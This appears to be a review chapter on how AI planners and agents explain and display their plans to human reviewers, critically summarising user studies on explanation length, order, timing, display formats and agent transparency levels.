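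Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested these ideas in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Each of 27 participants saw 12 maps, possibly out of date, each showing the robot's route, and judged whether the route was the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for one usually answered correctly, whether they received the minimal explanation or the full list of differences. In a separate study, participants explained routes to a teammate with a faulty map. Those given no instruction about length mostly marked every difference, while those who had to be brief mostly produced the minimal set, although they had never heard of it.

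Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but they still did so in about a third of the 40 cases, even though the route was already the best one on their own map and needed no explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests to scoring that encouraged caution and to the difficulty of working out the best route unaided. Explicable plans also had a much higher average cost, at 16 compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plans. The robot's best plans needed 2.5 corrections on average, while compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

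The study did not measure workload. It also included no impossible routes, although participants were told that there might be some and that they would lose 400 points for accepting one. It therefore doesn't show whether explanations help people catch a plan that can't work. Explicable plans also carry a risk, because they fit the reviewer's model even where that model is wrong. A reviewer who approves the longer route never learns about the collapsed wall and will judge the next plan with the same outdated map.

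Even the minimal explanation may be longer than people need. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) describes software trained to predict which actions people would find understandable. In one example, a robot takes a box to an inspection station. The software predicted that people would accept the detour if told only that fragile boxes need inspection there, since they could infer that this box was fragile. The shorter explanation is convenient when that inference is right, but a person who makes it has not checked the box. A survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), adds that a plan can have several minimal explanations and that people value some more than others. The number of corrections in an explanation is therefore only a rough guide to how much it helps.

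### Abstraction, order and timing

Another way to shorten an explanation is to replace several details with their common cause. In *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020), participants imagined that a robot was guiding them out of an office building where an earthquake had trapped them. With abstraction, the robot could say that the power was out and give details only where the person needed them, instead of explaining separately that a keypad had locked one of the doors and that the lift had stopped. It needed 4.3 explanations on average, compared with about 9 for two methods that gave every detail. Participants who received the abstracted explanations also reported the lowest mental demand and time pressure. They questioned 3.2 of the robot's 36 actions on average, compared with 4.7 and 7.2 for the other methods.

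These results are promising but hard to interpret. The average of 3.2 is close to the number of odd actions the researchers planted, which was three, but it doesn't show that people questioned the right ones. The paper reports an accuracy of 94.4% for abstracted explanations and 86.6% and 77.5% for the others. The 94.4% is 51 out of 54, but 54 is the total number of responses the researchers kept from 68 participants, so it is unclear how many people saw each kind of explanation. The researchers also excluded anyone who took more than four minutes, which may have removed the people who found the task hardest.

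In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), people needed less time to understand a selective explanation of a robot's route than a naive one. Combining all three reasons studied in one explanation did not improve their understanding.

The order of an explanation matters because people revise their expectations as they listen. A traveller who chooses a hotel and then hears that the conference has moved across town has to choose again. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) trained software on the orders in which people chose to explain a series of dangers. The best predictor of those orders was how much each new fact changed the listener's plan. In one test case, the learned order changed the plan gradually, while the alternatives made it swing back and forth.

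The researchers then tested the learned order on new participants, who had to escape from a damaged nuclear plant drawn as a maze. Participants found out one at a time which of seven marked locations were dangerous. Some received these facts in the learned order, some in random order, and some in order of distance from the starting point.

| Order of the facts | People kept | Mental demand | Temporal demand | Effort | Frustration | Weighted workload | Correct escape plans |
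|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 27 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.1 | 25.9 | 41.9 | 26 (96%) |
| Random | 48 | 63.1 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 34.0 | 52.5 | 41 (85%) |
| By distance | 12 | 57.4 | 69.9 | 66.9 | 43.9 | 58.4 | 8 (67%) |

The learned order had the lowest workload and the most correct plans. Most of its workload advantage over the order by distance came from lower time pressure, effort and frustration, while the mental demand scores were only about a point apart. The weighted score leaves out the performance scale, so it can't be compared with an ordinary NASA-TLX total. The groups are also very uneven in size because the researchers kept only 87 of 163 participants, again excluding people who failed a check or took more than four minutes. The smallest group had only 12 people left, so two more correct plans would have raised its success rate from 67% to 83%.

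An agent can also explain its plan in stages while carrying it out. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) had 150 people supervise a simulated Mars rover while solving three spatial puzzles. The participants' introduction to the task left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera, so some sensible actions looked strange. Participants marked each of 30 actions as questionable or not, including two wrong actions that the researchers had inserted at random.

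| When the explanation came | People kept | Actions questioned, on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 19 | 7.3 | 80.4% |
| Split at random and spread evenly over the run | 19 | 8.8 | 74.6% |
| In parts, each timed to the actions it explained (three versions) | 56 | 4.9–5.3 | 85.2–87.2% |

Workload on the NASA-TLX was significantly lower with the timed explanations than with the other two arrangements. The random split divided the explanation into the smallest parts, one fact at a time, yet it led to the most questions and the lowest accuracy. Smaller parts evidently don't help if a fact comes after the action it explains.

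The study can't show whether timing helps people catch errors, because the researchers excluded everyone who missed either of the two wrong actions. The remaining groups could differ only in how often they questioned sound actions. People who heard all the explanations at the start questioned sound actions about five times each, and people with timed explanations did so about three times. This is a useful reduction in underreliance, but the study didn't measure overreliance.

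The method also requires the person to watch the run. A traveller who has to approve the whole Lisbon plan before the agent pays for anything must decide before the explanations appear. The agent could print each reason beside its step, but the traveller would still have to read them all before deciding.

### Matching a run to its plan

A reviewer who has approved a plan may later want to know whether the agent followed it. This is harder than it sounds. Oota and colleagues gave two annotators 100 runs by language-model agents in the simulated household and asked whether each run preserved the structure of the plan the agent had declared. The annotators agreed on 71% of the runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.35:

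kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures imply that the annotators would have agreed on about 55% of the runs by chance. Their actual agreement was only about a third of the way from 55% to 100%.

In one run from the paper, the agent planned to find a pillow and put it on the sofa, then do the same with a second pillow. It took the first pillow from an armchair and immediately tried to take the second. It then carried the first to the sofa, went back to the armchair and took the second. One reader could say that the agent followed its plan apart from a false start, and another could say that it broke the order by trying to take the second pillow too soon.

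Oota and colleagues also wrote a rule-based program to make the same judgement on many more runs. It agreed with the two annotators (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34) about as well as they agreed with each other. By its count, agents given their plan only as text followed the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. On the household tasks, the model Qwen3.6-35B kept to 36.5% of plans with four or five steps, 9.5% of those with six or seven, and 1.2% of those with eight to ten. Some decline is inevitable because a longer plan has more steps that can fail to match. If each step had an independent 80% chance of matching, the rates would be roughly 37%, 23% and 13%. The actual rates fell faster, so each step also seems to have been less likely to match in longer plans. Agents also rarely kept to nested plans, but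 those had about twice as many steps as simple sequences, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to nesting and how much to length.

Software can enforce the order by giving the agent one part of the plan at a time. Even then, the agents completed every part of their nested plans in only 30% to 41% of household runs, because they ran out of permitted actions or stopped early. Many of the incomplete runs still succeeded. DeepSeek-V4 reached the goal in 84% of its runs with nested plans but finished the whole plan in only 37%, so nearly half of its runs succeeded with part of the plan unfinished. A reviewer who rejected every run that departed from its plan would have rejected all of those successful runs.

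## Lists, tables, maps, timelines and graphs

A reviewer sees a plan's steps, branches and dependencies only as they are displayed on screen. The same six steps can appear as a numbered list, bars on a timeline or boxes joined by arrows. Each form makes some checks quick but makes the reviewer rely on memory for others.

Freedman, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on User Interfaces and Scheduling and Planning*, observe that the interfaces of automated planners have matured more slowly than the planners themselves. Their collection includes papers on visualizations for an explainable planning agent and on a system that would help astronauts traveling to Mars manage their own schedules. The Mars paper sorts the rules for such a schedule by resources, timing and people. For example, a crew can use only so much oxygen or power in a given period, and one activity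 may have to come before another. The system's display began as a timeline for spacewalks, a format that suits the timing rules. Readers can easily see on a timeline that two activities overlap, but not that together they would use too much power, unless the designer adds a running total of power use.

The other formats have similar strengths and gaps, as the Lisbon trip shows.

| Format | Easy to see | Easy to miss | In the Lisbon plan |
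|---|---|---|---|
| List | Order | Which steps depend on each other | Payment follows the choice of fare, but nothing links the hotel to the flight dates |
| Table | Differences between options on one measure | How one choice affects another | One fare is the cheapest, but it may leave the traveller without a hotel room |
| Map | Distance, routes and places to avoid | Time and money | The hotel is near the venue, but the flight home may leave too early |
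| Timeline | Overlaps, gaps and length | Why one step waits for another | The flight home overlaps the last session, but the ticket may be non-refundable |
| Graph | Dependencies that somebody has drawn | Dates, and dependencies that nobody has drawn | The calendar entry needs both payments, but the length of the hotel stay is missing |

### One plan as a list and as a graph

As a list, the Lisbon plan looks like this:

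1. Search for flights that leave on Wednesday and return on Friday.
2. Pick the cheapest fare.
3. Find a hotel near the venue.
4. Pay for the flight.
5. Pay for the hotel.
6. Put both bookings in the calendar.

As a graph, with an arrow wherever one step uses the result of another, it looks like this:

```
1 Search flights -> 2 Pick fare -> 4 Pay for flight --+

+--> 6 Calendar
3 Find hotel ------------------> 5 Pay for hotel -----+
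```

Suppose the traveller wants a different flight and needs to know which other steps that affects. With the list, the traveller checks whether each of the four steps after step 2 uses the flight. Paying for the flight (step 4) and making the calendar entry (step 6) do, paying for the hotel doesn't, and finding a hotel doesn't seem to. With the graph, the traveller follows the arrows from step 2 to step 4 and on to step 6, and gets the same answer by looking at two steps instead of four.

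The answer is wrong if the new flight is overnight, because the traveller then doesn't need the first hotel night. The graph has no arrow from the fare to the hotel because whoever drew it didn't think of one. Someone following the arrows therefore never looks at the hotel, while someone working through the list has to consider it and may remember the date. A timeline would show the conflict even though nobody had foreseen it, because the bar for the flight would run through Wednesday night directly above the bar for the hotel.

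### Choosing between several plans

Sometimes the reviewer has to pick one plan from several. St. John, Manes and Osga (2002), in *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, designed displays for a naval officer who must choose an aircraft to intercept an unknown intruder. Four former Navy officers and specialists helped them list 14 factors that affect the choice, and they narrowed these to range, weapons, fuel and the availability of a tanker. They showed the values either in a table or as "spider graphs", and placed each version either below the map or on it. A spider graph combines an aircraft's values in one shape, with good values pushing the outline outwards in blue and bad ones pulling it inwards in red.

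The designers rated their own four displays on seven criteria as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or mixed (0). The paper reports no test with users.

| Criterion | Table below map | Table on map | Spider graphs below map | Spider graphs on map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the map | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Reading single values | + | + | + | 0 |
| Combining one aircraft's values | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Relating the values to the map | − | 0 | − | + |
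| Ranking the aircraft | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Comparing one value across aircraft | + | + | 0 | − |
| Room for the map | − | + | − | + |

The table on the map had the best ratings, with four favourable and none unfavourable. St. John and colleagues point out that ranking it first assumes the criteria are equally important. If a favourable rating counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as −1, the table on the map scores 4 and the spider graphs on the map score 2. The graphs would score higher only if relating the values to the map mattered more than three times as much as each of the other criteria. It might matter that much to an officer worried about restricted airspace, but not to one looking for the aircraft with the most fuel.

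All four displays also have room for notes such as "Inexperienced pilot", because the software's evaluation leaves out the pilot's skill and the condition of the aircraft. Without such a note, users could mistake a high score for a complete assessment.

In *Usability of pre-flight planning interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider tools*, Feldman, Martin and colleagues had 16 people check the routes of four small drones before take-off, each using two displays that NASA had studied. The first was a dashboard that showed the hazards for all four drones at once. The second showed one drone at a time on a map, and the user could drag its route to a new position.

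| Measure | Dashboard | One drone at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Time to count all hazards (9 people) | 13.9 seconds | 25.3 seconds |
| Time to count hazards of one type (11 people) | 4.0 seconds | 25.8 seconds |
| Workload, first set of tasks | 36.1 | 38.4 |
| Workload, second set of tasks | 33.3 | 40.5 |

Both time differences were significant, but neither workload difference was. People using the second display had to click through the drones and keep a running count in their heads, which probably explains most of the delay. The larger time difference is less reliable, because a technical fault forced the researchers to ask some users of the second display about a different type of hazard. The times also cover only people who answered correctly with both displays, so they provide no evidence about accuracy. The conditions in the workload comparison also differed in how people changed routes.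 They drew on a paper map when they used the dashboard and dragged the routes on the screen when they used the other display.

The map helped people notice an obstacle, but most overlooked a battery problem that depended on the length of the route. Eight people used the map to check a drone route that passed close to some people fishing by a creek. All eight noticed this hazard, which was marked with a circle, and changed the route to avoid it, six of them by moving a waypoint north. But the drone already had too little battery charge, and the warning about this remained after the change. Only two people said they had considered the battery, although the information was on the screen. The route changed from yellow to red where the risk increased, and a side panel updated after every change.

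*Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning* (Fouse, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) compared two views in LADON, a planner that searches commercial shipping schedules for ways to launch and recover drones at sea. The "list view" shows each plan with its measurements, a map and its equipment. The "model view" lines up the measurements of many plans in a table. Twenty-two people used both views, half starting with each, and rated statements from 1 to 10.

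| Statement | List view | Model view | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was easy to complete | 8.32 | 7.45 | .031 |
| I accurately assessed the plans | 6.82 | 8.09 | .076 |
| I could use the system successfully | 8.18 | 9.32 | .107 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant at the usual .05 level, and that is weak evidence because the questionnaire had 13 statements. If the two views were the same and the statements were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The ratings also don't show whether anyone chose the best plan.

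People used the model view for a first pass through many plans and for questions such as which plan covers the shortest distance. They used the list view to compare two or three plans more closely, for example to see how a launch equipment failure would affect each one. Several people switched back and forth between the views. Fouse and colleagues concluded that remembering the context during each switch took effort, and proposed a single screen with elements of both.

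### Finding the way through a long record

A format can also help someone read a record of finished work. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies the long texts in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. Its software uses a second language model to sort the text into four phases (defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer) and to summarise each part. One display shows the phases as four blocks that open when clicked. Another places them along a timeline, where the width of each phase depends on its number of steps. In both, the reader can click through to the original text.

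In one of the study's records, 88% of the steps were rechecking. The blocks start out the same size, so they don't show this proportion, though a separate bar chart does. The timeline makes it obvious but leaves only an eighth of its width for the other three phases.

Eighteen people used both layouts and the plain text, each with a different problem.

| Median or count | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
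|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Ease, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Quality of summary, from 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 people | 13 people | 8 people |
| Judged the final answer correctly | 17 people | 17 people | 16 people |

The blocks significantly reduced workload compared with the plain text, and the timeline significantly improved the ease rating. One participant called the plain text "a book without chapters". Neither layout saved a significant amount of time. Felder and colleagues suggest that people spent time exploring the new displays, or that the extra clicking cancelled out the time saved on reading.

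People estimated the share of checking much better with the two displays because both printed the figure. Judging the final answer was easy in all three conditions, so the study can't show whether a layout helps people catch errors. The timeline's low score for finding the confident step may be partly due to disagreement about the right answer. With the two layouts, four people chose a much earlier step, and one of them argued that the model had already solved the problem by then.

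The researchers had also designed a graph with boxes and arrows, but they dropped it after a pilot with four experts. One expert liked the arrows, while the other three preferred the blocks and the timeline. In long records, the crossing lines offered no advantage over reading from top to bottom or left to right. The arrows added little information because reasoning records seldom branch.

### Whether a graph lowers the workload

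Software projects have many more cross-connections than a reasoning record, so they are a better test for a graph. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared two interfaces for directing an AI agent that writes code. Eight developers had a chat window, and another eight had the same window with a graph beside it. The graph showed up to eight functional parts of the project as boxes, joined by arrows with labels such as "feeds into", and highlighted the parts the agent had just changed. Each developer made three changes to a text-formatting program, with 15 minutes for each, and then answered questions about how the program worked.

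| Measure | Graph and chat | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension points, group total | 44 | 44 |
| … about relationships between parts | 37 | 27 |
| … about exact places in the code | 7 | 17 |
| Mental demand, from 0 to 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Effort, from 0 to 6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Frustration, from 0 to 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Performance, from 0 (perfect) to 6 (failure) | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Trust in the agent, from 4 to 20 | 17 | 18 |
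| Minutes for the first, second and third change | 10.1, 10.3, 9.6 | 9.5, 14.5, 11.9 |

The ratings and times are medians. Both groups scored 44 of a possible 128 points on comprehension overall. Developers with the graph did better on questions about how the parts fit together, while those without it did better on questions about where to find something in the code. This is consistent with the graph's content, which included relationships but not the file structure.

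The samples are too small to be sure of even this. Chou and colleagues measured differences with Cliff's delta, which compares every person in one group with every person in the other:

delta = (pairs in which the graph user scores higher − pairs in which the chat user scores higher) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the eight graph users with each of the eight chat users gives 64 pairs. On questions about relationships, the graph user scored higher in about 29 more pairs than the chat user did (delta = 0.45). But the 95% confidence interval for delta ran from −0.15 to 0.81, and the intervals for every other comprehension measure also included zero. An AI model scored the answers three times, with a fourth run to settle disagreements, and no independent person checked the scores.

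These results don't show that the graph lowered workload, because mental demand was half a point higher with it on a seven-point scale and effort was half a point lower. The researchers interpret this as people thinking more without finding the work more of a strain. That may be right, but developers with the graph also rated their own performance worse, even though all the code in both groups passed its tests. The lower trust is equally hard to interpret, since it could reflect a more realistic view of the agent or discomfort with an unfamiliar display.

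The clearest difference was in speed over time. Developers without the graph took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later changes than on the first, while those with it kept roughly the same pace. Delta was −0.80, with an interval from −0.95 to −0.37. Perhaps the graph saved people from working out the project again each time. The researchers had not planned this comparison and call for another study to confirm the result.

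The graph didn't replace other ways of checking, either. Developers sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat, and some wanted tests or a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code before trusting a change. All eight admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. The graph also showed the project, not the agent's plan, so it could help a developer see where a change belonged but not check the steps before the agent carried them out.

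In a second study, *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), twelve people planned trips and personal schedules with a language model, once through ordinary chat and once with a graph added. The graph showed the user's own reasoning, for example that group size affects the type of accommodation, which in turn affects the budget. Halfway through each task, the researcher added three conflicting requirements. Mental demand was again higher with the graph (p = .041), but overall workload did not differ (p = .507).

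People rated the graph much higher than chat, with averages of 5.8 and 3.3 out of 7, on a questionnaire the researchers wrote for the study. Many of the questions were about things the graph was built to provide, such as seeing how ideas depend on each other. Some users said they could correct one box instead of explaining the whole request again. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the finished plans contained fewer errors.

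### Highlighting and memory

Designers can also keep the format and draw attention to part of it. Tintarev and Masthoff (2016), in *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, tested both this and hiding detail in four experiments. In three of them, people memorised eight words, answered questions about a plan and then tried to write down the words. The memory task was meant to measure how much mental capacity people had to spare while working with the plan.

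| People | What the researchers varied | Effect on answers and words remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 66, online | Text plan with steps grouped or ungrouped, fixed or clickable | None |
| 67, online | Delivery plan drawn as a graph: plain, highlighted or filtered | None, until the analysis allowed for memory |
| 67, in a laboratory | A simpler version of the delivery graph, with training | None |

Grouping steps and letting people open the groups seemed, if anything, to make answers slightly worse. Some questions were about the lowest-level details, which people had to open the groups to find. A shorter first screen may not mean less work.

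In the delivery plan, a user could select an object such as a guitar. The highlighted version then marked every step involving the guitar and the steps those depended on, while the filtered version hid all other steps. In the online experiment, a benefit from highlighting appeared only when the analysis accounted for how many digits each person could remember. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that highlighting helped people with poorer memory less, but the negative coefficient they report would normally mean that it helped them more, so it is unclear who benefited. In the laboratory experiment, people with better visual memory answered more questions correctly whichever version they used.

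The remaining experiment tested highlighting on its own. In 144 trials, 35 students saw a small plan and a statement such as "Give some grapes to Mary", and decided whether the statement was true of the plan. Highlighting the relevant steps made them faster and more accurate. Highlighting other steps led to the most errors, particularly when the statement was true. The students had apparently learned to look at the highlighted steps first, and sometimes decided that a step was missing when it was in the plan but not highlighted. An agent that highlights the steps it rates as important could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

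### When the format matters

Format made the clearest difference when the display had already gathered or calculated the information needed to answer a question. Counting hazards was quick when they were all on one screen, and estimating the share of checking was easy when the screen gave the number. The graph in *Vibe-GUIDE* seems to have helped with questions about relationships but not with questions about locations. Before choosing a format, a designer therefore needs to know what the reviewer has to decide. A table is enough to compare fares for the Lisbon trip, but to check whether the flight home clashes with the last session, the traveller needs a timeline that also includes the conference programme.

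Practice with the format probably matters too, although the evidence is less direct. Participants in the LADON study generally preferred whichever view they used second, which suggests that some of their preference came from getting used to the task. Before the final experiment on the delivery plan, six pairs of people tried the display. They hardly used the highlighting and struggled with the symbols. Tintarev and Masthoff also cite research in which people's experience with bar charts or radar charts, which are similar to spider graphs, affected which type they found easier.

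In another study they cite, people preferred a visual display but made better decisions with text. Developers in *Vibe-GUIDE* had only one short warm-up task with the graph, and *RETRACE* participants had only a brief tutorial, so neither study shows how well these displays would work for someone who reviews plans every day. To find out, researchers would have to let reviewers practise with each format until they stopped getting faster, and then give them plans with known faults.

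## Displays that show the system's reasons, forecasts and confidence

A list or timeline shows the steps of a plan, but not why the system chose them or how likely they are to work. A transparency display adds some of this. For the Lisbon trip, it could show that the agent picked the noon flight home because it was the cheapest of 14, that the traveller will probably miss the last session, and that the fare may change within the hour.

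### Three levels on one screen

Many of these displays follow the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next, and Chen's model has a level of display for each. Level 1 shows what the system proposes and what the proposal is meant to achieve. Level 2 adds the reasons for the proposal. Level 3 adds the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. Researchers call a display with all three levels "Level 1+2+3".

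In a task from the University of Western Australia, students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). The screen showed each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it (lower was better for all three). It also showed how much each of the three counted on that mission. Yellow symbols on a map marked conditions such as rain, which changed one of the numbers only if they lay on a vehicle's path. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and left the other as Plan B. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, used a similar screen with an intermediate level of transparency.

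In an invented mission, travel time counts for 80% of the choice. The drone would normally take 30 minutes and the ground vehicle 36, but a thunderstorm on the drone's path adds 14 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the right choice. The Recommender does not account for the storm and proposes the drone.

| Levels shown | What the operator sees | How the operator can catch the error |
|---|---|---|
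| 1 | The drone is Plan A, and travel time has the largest row in the table of weights | Find the storm on the map, add 14 to 30, and compare 44 with 36 |
| 1+2 | The table also marks the drone as "better" on time, and bars show 30 and 36 | Do the same sum and notice that the result differs from the bar |
| 1+2+3 | Each bar also carries a symbol and a number for every condition the Recommender counted | Notice that the storm is on the map but not above the drone's bar |

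With the fullest display, the operator can find the mistake without adding up any numbers. If the Recommender had accounted for the storm but added 4 minutes instead of 14, the operator would only have to compare two printed numbers.

Researchers apply the levels loosely, so two displays labelled Level 3 may have little in common. On this screen, Level 3 shows forecasts of how weather and traffic will change each vehicle's scores, but the same calculations could also count as reasons, and they include no uncertainty. Tatasciore and colleagues added the Recommender's confidence separately. In other experiments, Level 3 includes uncertainty, such as a warning that nobody knows how much fog will slow a vehicle down.

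### Whether more information means more work

A fuller display should add to the reviewer's workload, because there is more to read and relate to the rest of the plan. But it could also save work, because the reviewer needs the information anyway. If the screen doesn't show how the storm affects the drone, the operator has to find the storm, calculate its effect and remember the result while looking at the other vehicle.

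van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, set out both arguments and reviewed the experiments that bear on them. Their search covered work published from 2000 to the start of 2021, and 17 studies met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. In six of these, people responded to a system's proposals, which is the closest to reviewing a plan. In five they supervised a system and could take over, and in six they only watched it.

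Workload rose in only two studies, and neither clearly shows strain. In one, people watching a robotic member of a military squad took longer looks at the display when it had more symbols, but they may just have been reading them. In the other, a robot explained its movements in text, and people's NASA-TLX scores rose mainly because of the physical demand scale. The researchers suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort. None of the studies of proposals found a change in workload.

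Van de Merwe and colleagues counted results instead of pooling them, because the studies reported their statistics too differently. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, so the smaller studies could easily have missed a modest increase. The findings on accuracy are more positive. In three of the studies of proposals, people with fuller displays accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones, and only one study that measured this found no effect. Response times showed no pattern. People responded more slowly in one study and faster in two, and one study found no difference.

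Two of the six studies had people defend a military base with air, land and sea vehicles. An agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and the participant picked the best one. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known experiment on managing several vehicles in this way. Stowers and colleagues (2020) followed it with *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, fuller displays in both studies led people to use the agent's advice more accurately, without increasing the time they took or their workload.

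Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) later found the opposite in *Effect of Automation Transparency in the Management of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. In their study, fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with the advice, less likely to reject it when it was wrong, and worse overall at telling good advice from bad.

### Reasons and complacency in RoboLeader

The US Army Research Laboratory had already studied whether an agent's reasons make people more or less careful. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants worked with RoboLeader, a software agent that manages a group of robots for one person. They supervised a convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and a robotic ground vehicle while watching camera feeds for targets and receiving messages from a commander. When something might be happening on the route, RoboLeader could suggest a detour, which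 the participant accepted or rejected. Some suggestions were wrong, and the researchers treated accepting them as a sign of complacency. Each participant saw only one of three amounts of reasoning in RoboLeader's messages.

In the first experiment, the map showed possible events on the current route but nothing about the detour. Participants who saw RoboLeader's reasons were less complacent. But when the messages also included information that was hard to interpret, participants became complacent again, chose worse routes, and matched their trust less well to the agent's performance. For a traveller, such information might be a note that demand for a hotel is "changing", which sounds relevant but doesn't help them decide whether to accept the booking.

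In the second experiment, the map showed possible events on both routes. RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to complacency, and the results depended more on differences between participants. Performance was again poorer with the ambiguous information, but decisions were faster, so measuring only time could have made the information seem helpful. The reasons probably mattered more in the first experiment because participants had no other evidence about the detour.

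### The Western Australia experiments

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have used the vehicle-selection screen in a series of experiments, which makes their results easier to compare. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested added information with and without a recommendation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments in which people chose how much information to see. Most participants in the series were students, and after each mission they learned whether they had chosen correctly.

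The table compares the fullest display with a simpler one in each experiment. The first figure in each pair is for the simpler display.

| What else the researchers varied | People, missions each | Simpler display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Seconds per correct choice | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the advice | 193, 120 | Levels 1+2 | 88%, 94% | No significant difference | 18.0, 13.5 | 57.6, 53.0 (of 100) |
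| Confidence labels | 131, 200 | Level 1 | 86%, 91% | 72%, 73% | 11.7, 10.7 | 4.5, 4.2 (of 10) |
| Whether there was a recommendation | 142, 120 | Medium information | Overall accuracy did not differ significantly | – | 19.9, 15.7 | 59.3, 52.9 (of 100) |
| Choice of display, first experiment | 73, 150 | Level 1 | 88%, 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not measured separately |
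| Choice of display, second experiment | 88, 150 | Level 1 | Higher with the fullest display | No significant difference | Faster with the fullest display | No significant difference |

In the reliability experiment, accepting right advice counted only if the person also correctly said whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so its percentages reflect a stricter standard.

The fullest display helped people accept good advice, but it didn't help them catch bad advice. In the confidence experiment, the Recommender was right on 75 out of 100 missions. The fullest display raised the number of correct choices per 100 missions from about 82.5 to 86.5, but people still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations.

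This pattern can look better than it is, because researchers often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Using the average rates, d′ rises from 1.66 to 1.95. The paper's own figures, calculated for each person first, rise from 1.81 to 2.15. This higher sensitivity suggests that people could tell right advice from wrong more easily, but they also became readier to agree. If their readiness to agree had stayed the same, a d′ of 1.95 would have meant accepting about 89% of the right advice and rejecting about 77% of the wrong. Instead, they accepted 91% and rejected 73%. The fuller display made it possible to catch more errors, but people used it mainly to agree faster and more often.

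Before these missions, participants had completed 20 without the Recommender. They chose correctly about 83% of the time, took about 14 seconds per mission and rated their workload at 4.2. With the Recommender's simplest display, they were about 2.5 seconds faster per mission but no more accurate, and they rated their workload slightly higher. This comparison is rough because the unaided missions were practice, but it suggests that advice without reasons may save time without improving accuracy or reducing workload.

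In the reliability experiment, the Recommender gave correct advice on either 65% or 90% of missions. With the intermediate display, people accepted less of the correct advice when the Recommender was less reliable. With the fullest display this underreliance disappeared, apparently because people could judge each recommendation separately instead of going by the Recommender's record. Reliability still affected overreliance with the fullest display. People rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the reasons less closely when the advice was usually right, as the cost-benefit account of checking would predict. The 65% rejection rate is imprecise, because the more reliable Recommender gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions.

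### No information, some or a lot

Adding a lot of information can create less work than adding a medium amount, but more than adding none. In the experiment that varied recommendations, people with no added information took 14.2 seconds and had an average workload of 51.3. Those with a lot took 15.7 seconds and had a workload of 52.9, while those with a medium amount took 19.9 seconds and had a workload of 59.3.

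The medium display showed each vehicle's final scores, and the high display also showed the sums behind them. People who can see the parts of a sum can check the score by matching those parts with the map, instead of redoing the sum. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the high display's advantage to its simple symbols, which people can take in quickly.

The comparison with no information is less fair. After each choice, people with medium or high information also had to say whether the information was accurate, and they probably checked it while choosing a vehicle. Some of the extra time they took, compared with people who had no information, may therefore come from this question rather than from the display.

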